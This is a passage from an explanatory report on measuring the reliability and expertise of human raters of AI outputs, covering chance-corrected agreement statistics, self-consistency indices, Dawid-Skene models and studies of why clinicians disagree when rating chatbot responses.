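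A test that counts "don't know" as a mistake can penalise experienced people for their caution. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same kind of bumblebee. Those with more experience answered "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54) and gave fewer wrong answers, but they seemed to give slightly fewer right ones too.

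### Agreement with other raters

Without an answer key, a developer can compare raters with one another. This assumes that raters mostly make different mistakes, so their agreement reflects the quality they are judging.

As with the Chicago students, raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 80. That sounds respectable, but two people who accepted 90% of outputs at random would agree more often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

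kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each accept 90% of outputs, by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 of them and both reject 0.1 × 0.1, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 80% of outputs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

The totals also show that both raters accepted 80 of the same outputs and that each rejected ten that the other accepted, so they have no rejections in common. A developer who hired them to find bad outputs has learned almost nothing about which outputs are bad. If each rater rejected ten outputs at random, they would have no rejections in common about a third of the time, so the negative sign doesn't show that they have opposing standards.

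If each rater had accepted 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.60. The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how common the quality being rated is. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that agreement also depends on the number of categories and on how intensively raters trained. If one project reports a kappa of 0.7 and another reports 0.5, the first did not necessarily hire better raters.

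Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it still works when some of them have skipped items:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the example, the raters disagree on 20% of outputs. Their 200 verdicts include 180 acceptances and 20 rejections, and two of them drawn at random would differ 18.1% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.181, which is again about −0.11. A version of alpha for ordered scores treats a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. *mimeo* (2026), a study that used a panel of LLM judges, applied the unordered version to verdicts and the ordered version to scores.

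For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Suppose one rater gives three replies scores of 1, 2 and 3 for manipulativeness, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The variance between items is 1, the variance between raters is 2 and the residual variance is 0, so the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Some versions leave out the variance between raters because they measure only whether raters put items in the same order with the same gaps, and these would give the two raters a perfect 1.

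In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, four raters' individual median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Any one of them could identify the worst categories, but a cutoff such as "block everything above 3" would have very different effects depending on whose ratings the developer used.

Preference comparisons produce no scores, so the intraclass correlation doesn't apply to them directly. *Why rate when you could compare?* proposes an index based on chess ratings. Each choice raises the chosen item's score and lowers the other's, and the index measures how often the lower-scored item wins. The index doesn't separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater, because either can make the lower-scored item win.

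High agreement on any of these measures doesn't prove skill. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a product evaluation, found an average kappa of 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and an LLM judge. It describes the judge's higher agreement as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority". If the experts make different mistakes, a rater whose answers lie near the middle of the panel will agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other.

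With only two raters, a developer can't tell whose ratings are unusual. A larger panel can show which rater disagrees most with the others, but not whether that rater is wrong. For example, if four of the philosopher's students also rated the 100 replies, the counsellor would probably agree least with the rest of the panel.

### Consistency with oneself

A developer can test a rater's expertise without relying on other people's opinions by showing the rater the same items twice and comparing the ratings. This assumes only that a good judge will rate the same item similarly each time.

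Repetition alone is too easy to satisfy, because a rater who gives every reply a 5 is perfectly consistent. David Weiss and Shanteau therefore combined consistency with the ability to tell items apart. Their measure, from *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), is the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS:

CWS = discrimination between items / inconsistency on repeats

Discrimination is usually the variance between a rater's average scores for different items, multiplied by the number of times she rated each item. Inconsistency is the average variance between her scores for the same item. Suppose one rater scores three replies twice, giving them 2 and 3, 5 and 5, and 9 and 8. Her discrimination is 18.2 and her inconsistency is 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives a CWS of about 55. Another rater gives the same replies 5 and 7, 4 and 6, and 8 and 5. His discrimination is 1.2 and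 his inconsistency is 2.8, so his CWS is about 0.4. A rater who always answers 5 has no discrimination, so she gets no credit for being consistent.

The index doesn't use right answers, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. A rater who is asked to score manipulation but scores every reply by its length will distinguish sharply between replies and give the same reply the same score each time, so she will have an excellent CWS. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently without predicting anything. A high CWS shows that a rater is tracking some feature of the replies, but the developer still has to find out which feature it is.

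*Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) tested the CWS index on tasks with right answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, those with a higher CWS tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.46). Among 12 golfers putting at targets, the correlation was 0.68. But closeness to the group's average predicted the golfers' accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.89, probably because the golfers were all competent and had the same target. Whether a developer should prefer CWS or peer agreement may depend largely on how much she trusts the group.

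Results from professional work are mixed. According to Lee et al. (2012), researchers have applied the two ideas behind CWS to auditors, livestock judges and medical assessments, among others. *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins) found no significant difference among the scores of qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students, and no relationship between flight experience and the index. Either the pilots were no better at judging weather risks on paper, or the index failed to detect that they were.

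There is good evidence that raters of AI outputs contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports contradictions in existing datasets. One person scored the same chatbot exchange, a standard greeting in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

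Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They split these people into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

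The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the draws came only from the more consistent half of the raters instead of from all of them, and for 11 prompts (7.3%) when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to add the two comparisons. Removing the less consistent raters alone apparently flipped about 11% of the labels.

The reported 13-point shift in mean ratings has a similar problem, because it is the difference between the two halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. PluriHarms also includes many borderline prompts by design, and their labels flip easily. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips to expect anyway.

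A more serious doubt concerns what the study counted as inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly dangerous, and one theme can include both. A rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a dangerous one will have a high variance within that theme. The ratio treats this variance as inconsistency, although CWS would treat it as discrimination. The filter may therefore have removed some of the better raters.

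The half of raters who were more consistent by this measure also gave higher harm ratings. A developer who keeps only their ratings will train a stricter system, perhaps unintentionally. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. It may, but the data can't show which half's ratings were closer to the truth.

Ghafouri and colleagues' practical advice is better supported than their headline finding. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency in raters' answers, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank good raters, because a rater who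 repeats her answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. They also warn that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every such check.

### Statistical models of rater skill

A developer with several ratings for each item can estimate the right answers and the raters' skills together. The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference comparisons in which raters choose the first reply, the second reply or a tie.

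The model gives each rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix. One entry might be the chance that she calls a tie when the first reply is really better. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure, because it can distinguish a rater who avoids taking sides from one who often picks the wrong reply. The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
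2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is one thing or another. Statisticians call this the M-step.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item (the E-step).
4. Repeat the M-step and E-step until the numbers stop changing.

The E-step uses Bayes' rule:

P(truth is t, given the votes) ∝ (share of items whose truth is t) × (chance of rater 1's vote if the truth is t) × (chance of rater 2's vote if the truth is t) × …

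The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the sum of the results for all possible answers turns them into probabilities. Huang and colleagues define a rater's reliability score as her chance of answering correctly, averaged over the possible true answers.

The method often beats majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found an advantage of 6 to 7 percentage points when some annotators were adversarial, and of 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. But multiplying the raters' chances together is valid only if, among items with the same true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. When most raters share a mistake, the method can make the result worse.

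Suppose the counsellor and two generalists rate 100 replies, half of which are manipulative. The counsellor judges every reply correctly. Both generalists miss the subtle guilt trips, and each makes a few mistakes that the other doesn't.

| Replies | Number | Generalists | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle guilt trips | 20 | Both say fine | Manipulative |
| Obvious manipulation | 24 | Both say manipulative | Manipulative |
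| Obvious manipulation that one generalist misses | 6 | Split, with each missing 3 | Manipulative |
| Harmless replies | 40 | Both say fine | Fine |
| Harmless replies that one generalist flags | 10 | Split, with each flagging 5 | Fine |

Majority voting marks 30 replies as manipulative and 70 as fine, wrongly including the 20 guilt trips among the fine ones. In the first M-step, each generalist therefore seems to catch 90% of the manipulative replies and flag 7% of the fine ones. The counsellor seems to catch all the manipulative replies but flag 29% of the fine ones (20 of 70), because the model counts her correct verdicts on the guilt trips as false alarms.

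The E-step then compares two explanations for the votes on each guilt trip. The product is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.003, if the reply is manipulative, and 0.7 × 0.929 × 0.929 × 0.286, or 0.173, if it is fine. The model therefore gives the correct answer, "manipulative", a probability of only 1.7%.

With each further round, the model gives the counsellor's flags less weight, until it also rejects her ratings on the six obvious cases that one generalist missed. It ends up estimating the counsellor's reliability at about 83% and each generalist's at 93%, but the true figures are 100% and 72%. Its final labels are right for 74 replies, compared with 80 for a simple majority vote. Starting from the correct answers wouldn't fix this in principle, because the wrong solution fits the votes better than the true one.

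Experts can agree more often than they would if they judged independently. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts compared pairs of structures that a numerical score had also ranked. If two experts each vote against the score 20% of the time, independently of each other, they should disagree on 32% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicted, even after allowing for some comparisons being harder than others. The paper concludes that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacked. That criterion may be an insight, as the paper suggests, or a shared mistake, and it's impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

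A developer can give the model outside information about which answers and raters to trust. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video and sound, held the answers to a trusted gold set fixed and set the model to treat its in-house experts as reliable from the start. In the example, treating the counsellor as reliable from the start could preserve the counsellor's labels for the guilt trips. Doing the same for a philosopher who had overlooked them would make the mistake harder to correct, so the developer needs to know who is expert before the model can measure expertise.

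Huang and colleagues claim that the joint estimate avoids unfairly penalising raters who happened to get ambiguous items, but the standard model has no term for item difficulty. An extension called GLAD adds one by making the chance of a correct answer depend on the rater's ability multiplied by how easy the item is (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

Researchers who study reward learning use a very similar formula. They describe a rater with a rationality coefficient, usually written β, and add it to the Bradley–Terry model:

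P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)), where d = score of A − score of B

With β = 1, this is the ordinary formula, and a rater prefers a reply with a one-point lead 73% of the time. That rises to 95% with β = 3 and falls to 55% with β = 0.2 and 50% with β = 0. If each rater's β were known, a reward model could give more weight to the reliable raters. But one rater's choices aren't enough to separate β from the scores, because doubling β and halving every gap between scores leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

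*The Expertise Problem* (2022) defines expertise as how reliably a rater judges by her own underlying preferences. It measures this with a "rationality" parameter, β, which can vary from question to question. A counsellor might have a high β for family quarrels and a low one for tax advice. The term "rationality" overstates what β measures, because a rater who always prefers the longer reply would also have a high β.

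*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that with enough random questions, choices from raters with different positive values of β will reveal the true reward. It also shows that a less rational rater (one with a lower β) can sometimes be more informative, which affects whom to ask. A rater who never errs picks the better reply however small the gap in reward, so their choices don't show the gap's size. If a rater picks the better reply 73% of the time for one pair and 88% for another, we can infer that the second gap is about twice as large.

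The proof assumes that all raters respond to the same reward, with varying amounts of noise. If the counsellor applies a different standard from most raters, a model with this assumption will treat her disagreement as noise and give her a low β, however carefully she judges.

### Success at predicting outcomes

The counsellor who failed the philosopher's gold test needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the replies. It only has to cover the 25 items on which she and the answer key differ, because their identical answers to the other 75 can't affect which of them is more accurate. If she is right on 20 of the 25, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time.

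When raters disagree, their answers can sometimes be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the answer key. For some tasks this is straightforward. A developer can run disputed code on tests that neither rater wrote, or look up a disputed fact in a source that neither relied on. If two teachers disagree about an explanation, pupils' later test scores could provide the check. For a cardiac report, it might be a later scan, which takes longer and costs more.

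Outcome data can also be too limited to show how accurate experts are. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared security experts' ranking of risks with a large collection of recorded incidents. Agreement was 0.20 on a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the experts' ranking could be unrelated to the incidents or fairly close to them. The incident data covered only 17 of the 20 risks. Past incidents are also an imperfect test of experts who may have been trying to anticipate new ones.

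For manipulation, a developer could show some users the replies that only the counsellor rejects and other users the replies that only the philosopher rejects. Some weeks later, researchers could explain how each reply worked and ask the users whether they would make the same decision again. Their answers would be useful evidence, but wouldn't settle which rater was right. A man who was guilt-tripped into lending his brother money may not regret it if he gets it all back, and if the manipulation worked well enough, he may still feel that the decision was his own. An honest reply may also lead to a decision he regrets.

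The developer's reason for wanting the ratings also affects whether there is anything to check. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes: extending the developer's own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. The counsellor's 95% accuracy makes sense only if the ratings are evidence, because whether a reply is manipulative is then a fact independent of the key. If the developer has adopted the philosopher's account as its definition of manipulation, the key cannot be wrong and the counsellor's accuracy is 75%. Rejecting her would then be reasonable, although users might still object to the definition.

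When raters have the authority to decide a question, no outcome can show that they chose wrongly. If a representative group of users decides how much a chatbot should stress family duty, a developer can check that the users read the replies, understood the question and would answer the same way next week. A later event might change the users' minds, but it wouldn't show that someone else should have decided for them.

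## Why qualified experts disagree with one another

Even carefully chosen specialists often disagree. The two experts on each MultiPref item gave different labels half the time. When the experts who scored business proposals did so again three months later, most of their repeat scores differed from the originals. A developer needs to know the cause of a disagreement to choose a sensible response, because clearer instructions won't help a tired rater and a second look won't settle an argument about how much family duty should count.

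### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two experienced counsellors rate the reply that appeals to the man's guilt about his brother, and only one marks it acceptable. They could disagree for at least four reasons.

| Source | How it could divide the counsellors | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One misread the reply or clicked the wrong button | Show each counsellor the same item again later |
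| Vague instructions | One took "acceptable" to mean harmless, the other took it to mean good | Define the word and ask again |
| Missing context | One imagined a brother who always repays his debts, the other imagined a gambler | Add the facts and ask again |
| Framework disagreement | They agree on the question and the facts, but only one thinks a chatbot may ever appeal to guilt | See whether the disagreement survives the other checks, and whether each counsellor's stated standard predicts their ratings of new items |

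A developer identifies framework disagreement largely by ruling out the other three explanations, so a study that doesn't test for those will tend to overestimate it.

### Labelling the same items twice

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 computer science graduate students label 720 items in two formats. Each item had a conversation and two possible replies. In one format, the students scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies together and chose the better one or neither. The same two students labelled each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

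When the students compared replies directly, they made the same choice 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the students' preferences from their separate scores, agreement was 54%, with a kappa of 0.38. Direct comparisons were therefore not clearly more reliable than scores, although developers often assume they are.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same items divided the students in both formats. That should happen if the items cause the disagreement, for example because a prompt leaves out a crucial fact. But the amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with the amount in the other, and the two sets of most disputed items overlapped by only about a quarter. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

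Careless mistakes could produce the same pattern. With only two raters, one mistake can make an easy item look disputed, and the next will probably fall on a different item. Nobody labelled the items twice in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

Firm personal standards seem to have played a fairly small part. A student who switched formats made the same choice as before 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.50), only slightly more often than two different students agreed. But the students were not experts, and Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. Specialists with years of practice may have firmer standards.

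HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test models, provides better evidence on missing context. Doctors judged whether models' replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed about 61,000 of these judgements by 186 doctors, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Doctors had separately tagged some prompts as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as medically uncertain.

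Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If doctors had a 20% chance of disagreeing about a case, this would raise it to about 39%. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because developers can add missing facts to a case.

However, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Part of that effect may also come from the criteria. Doctors disagreed most, in 30% of cases, about whether a model had sought enough context, and the criteria for this presumably apply mainly to prompts that lack context.

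### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for framework disagreement. The researchers wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction, and varied how severe and how direct the prompts were. One user says his hangovers are ruining his work, while another mentions only that his after-work routine has become more "elaborate". Four models answered every prompt, for a total of 360 responses.

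Three psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated every response on eight factors. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored each factor from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for severity of harm meant the rater foresaw no harm.

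| Factor | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average | Reliability of a single rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
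| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The last column shows intraclass correlations, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still not good.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist and found three different standards:

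- Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that couldn't, even if they offered little help.
- Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead the user to seek help. A safe but cold answer was a failure, because the user might close the chat and not try again.
- Rater C stressed culture and circumstances. Advice that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is, so C wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

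The psychiatrists' standards differed most on boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), because few reminded the user that the response came from an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging such scores produces a number that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement.

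### How much of this is framework disagreement?

Part of the disagreement arises because some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. If their boundaries scores had differed only because of this, they would have been 0.69 points from the group's mean on a typical response. The actual distance was about 0.77, so consistent strictness could account for most of it. For severity of harm, the corresponding figures are 0.27 and 0.48, so strictness could account for a smaller share.

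Constant differences in strictness between raters also help explain why Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative (−0.20). Jafari and colleagues interpret this as some raters scoring high when others scored low, but alpha can be negative even if nobody's preferences are reversed. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, they would disagree every time, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ only half the time, so alpha would be close to −1.

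If each psychiatrist compared pairs of responses, a constant difference in strictness would cancel out, because a strict rater can still pick the better response. On boundaries, though, C would have given both responses a 2 in about 85% of random pairs, and so would have had no basis for choosing between them.

Even if experts were equally strict, they would still disagree about how to rank outputs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers used each rubric to rank ten AI outputs. In the later experiments, the median rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.43. If there were no ties, the two rubrics would put about 70% of pairs of outputs in the same order. Strictness doesn't affect a ranking, so the clinicians must have differed in some other way.

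The wording of the psychiatrists' rubric was another problem. On boundaries, a 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor and doesn't diagnose or plan treatment, but never mentions being an AI, fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the appropriate referral. C's reading is arguably closer to the text. The two may sincerely disagree about disclaimers, but they also had to give a single score for both the disclaimer and the referral.

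Jafari and colleagues also misread C's harm scores. They say C saw the most potential for harm, and they treat this as part of one coherent framework. But a 5 meant no harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean C saw the least potential for harm of the three. C may have used the scale backwards, but that would mean C thought nearly every response was likely to cause death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe. The scores make more sense if C found the responses safe but impersonal, with too little said about their limits. That view is also coherent, but it differs from the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

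Rater B may have formed one overall impression of each response and given it similar scores on all eight factors, instead of judging each one separately. B's averages all fell between 3.5 and 4.0, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90.

The psychiatrists disagreed about as much over responses about hallucinations as over those about suicidal thoughts, although according to the abstract, suicide and self-harm divided them most. In the paper's table, the average distance from the group's mean was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest was 0.461, for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues also picked the two categories from near opposite ends of a list of ten, which makes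 a low p-value easier to get.

Missing context clearly contributed to the disagreement too. The psychiatrists saw one message and one response, with no patient history and no chance to ask questions. Rater B said they had to imagine who would receive each response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Even Rater C's demand for disclaimers came partly from not knowing who the user was, so C might be less strict about a tool for a clinic's existing patients.

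Jafari and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so they can't say how often each one made a mistake. The study had only one psychiatrist for each framework, so they can't separate the framework's influence from that person's habits. They call the study an existence proof that needs replication with other experts. The interviews took place after the ratings, so some of the standards the psychiatrists described may be rationalisations, although C's is specific enough to predict most of C's boundary scores.

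These psychiatrists probably disagreed partly because they held different frameworks, most plausibly about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. But the study doesn't show that frameworks caused most of the disagreement. The psychiatrists' differences in strictness may not be typical either. In HealthBench, differences in strictness between the 186 doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, perhaps because they answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria.

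### Comparing percentages with coefficients

Other studies of experts seem to show much higher agreement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair. The gap between 71% and Jafari and colleagues' 0.087 doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's clinicians shared a standard and the three psychiatrists didn't.

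The two figures can't be compared in this way, because the percentage isn't corrected for chance. OpenAI doesn't give a corrected figure, but the table shows what kappa would be in three possible cases.

| Share of responses that clinicians call desirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree 71% of the time | Kappa if they agree 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
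| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

In HealthBench, for example, doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases, slightly above OpenAI's highest figure. But they judged that responses met the criteria 77% of the time, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at only about 0.36.

A low kappa can reflect real disagreement even when one answer is much more common. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians had a kappa of 0.47, which the paper attributes partly to such an imbalance. But a coefficient less sensitive to the imbalance was only slightly higher, at 0.50, so most of the disagreement was apparently real.

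The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the responses differ. If four good chatbots produce similar answers, there is little real variation, and even small disagreements make reliability look poor. The psychiatrists' scores for severity of harm averaged 3.9 or more out of 5, but reliability was only 0.186. If they had only judged whether each response was seriously harmful, they might well have agreed on nearly all of them.

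Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report a similar percentage for a very different task. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark built from real work in 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on the average comparison. Their agreement was 70.8%, where

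agreement = average of 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

and a grader's score is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Two graders therefore get half credit when only one of them calls a tie. If both chose at random among the three options, they would still score about 56%.

Chance agreement also varies by model. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two graders who picked the winner at random with those odds would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins about half the time, they would agree about 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from an expert's, but chance alone would produce the same pattern.

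They argue that kappa and alpha, which measure agreement between raters, suit these ordered scores less well, although both have versions designed for them. Without such a measure, it's hard to say how far the professionals shared a standard, but they didn't always agree on the winner, even after an hour. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

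### High agreement on suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with the three psychiatrists because it also reports a chance-corrected coefficient. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were suicidal. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. Experts can therefore agree fairly well about a subject as serious as suicide.

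Several things could explain the difference. The clinicians judged conversations of up to 20 turns, so they had more context. The simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate risk, which gave the clinicians larger differences to detect. The clinicians also trained beforehand, filled in a form with 30 specific items and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test and employed the researchers, so they may already have shared a professional outlook.

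Their rubric also settled the question that divided A and C. If a chatbot failed to remind the user that it was an AI, the rubric classed this as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, so a clinician who considered it a serious failing did not have to decide how many points to deduct.

### What calibration, adjudication and tighter rubrics can fix

Each of the usual remedies works on some sources of disagreement and not others.

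| Source | Longer calibration | Adjudication | Tighter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Helps little | Catches many, if raters recheck their own answers | Helps if it makes each judgement simpler |
| Vague instructions | Helps | Settles the item, but not the next one like it | Helps most |
| Missing context | Helps only if raters agree on what to assume | Helps only if the adjudicator can find the facts | Helps only if it says what to assume |
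| Framework disagreement | May hide it | Chooses one side | Leaves the choice to whoever writes the rubric |

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped. They worry that psychiatrists who discuss examples for long enough will converge because of social pressure, and that their ratings will then measure conformity. That is a real risk, but 90 minutes isn't long for eight scales, and another hour might have revealed that A and C were reading the boundaries scale differently. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had more feedback and agreed more, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed. A developer can reduce the risk of conformity by collecting independent ratings first and asking anyone who later changes a rating to give a reason other than the group's scores, such as having missed the last sentence.

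Jafari and colleagues also reject adjudication, because it assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to reveal. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The objection is strong for the dispute over disclaimers, where an adjudicator would impose one psychiatrist's standard. It is much weaker for disputes about correctness, where someone can look up the evidence, and it doesn't apply to slips.

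The choice of adjudicator may have little effect on the final labels. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one of the three raters on every conversation was a psychologist. The vote split two to one in 113 cases, and the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of them, so letting the psychologist decide would have given almost the same labels as a majority vote.

There is some evidence that tighter rubrics reduce disagreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the same suicide-risk test, credits narrower questions and a set order of steps with helping experts and LLM judges to agree. In HealthBench, doctors disagreed more on criteria that called for value judgements than on factual ones, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the response together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. HealthBench's criteria were already fairly specific, so rewriting a vague rubric might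 help more.

How much a rubric helps raters agree probably depends on which quality they are judging. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), nutrition experts scored 50 answers on a five-point scale, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for factual accuracy and 0.75 for completeness. *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, found low agreement among medical professionals on communication and attributes it to the subjectivity of judging tone, clarity and alarmism.

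But emotional qualities aren't always harder to judge. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user and only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. They rated 60 responses, and the second kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

A better rubric for boundaries could have separate questions for whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it offers a diagnosis or treatment plan. A and C would probably agree on the first question almost every time, and a generalist could answer it too. The developer would still have to decide how much to penalize a response for not saying it comes from an AI, but it could decide once instead of averaging a 4 and a 2 on hundreds of responses.

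## What conflicting ratings do to the reward model

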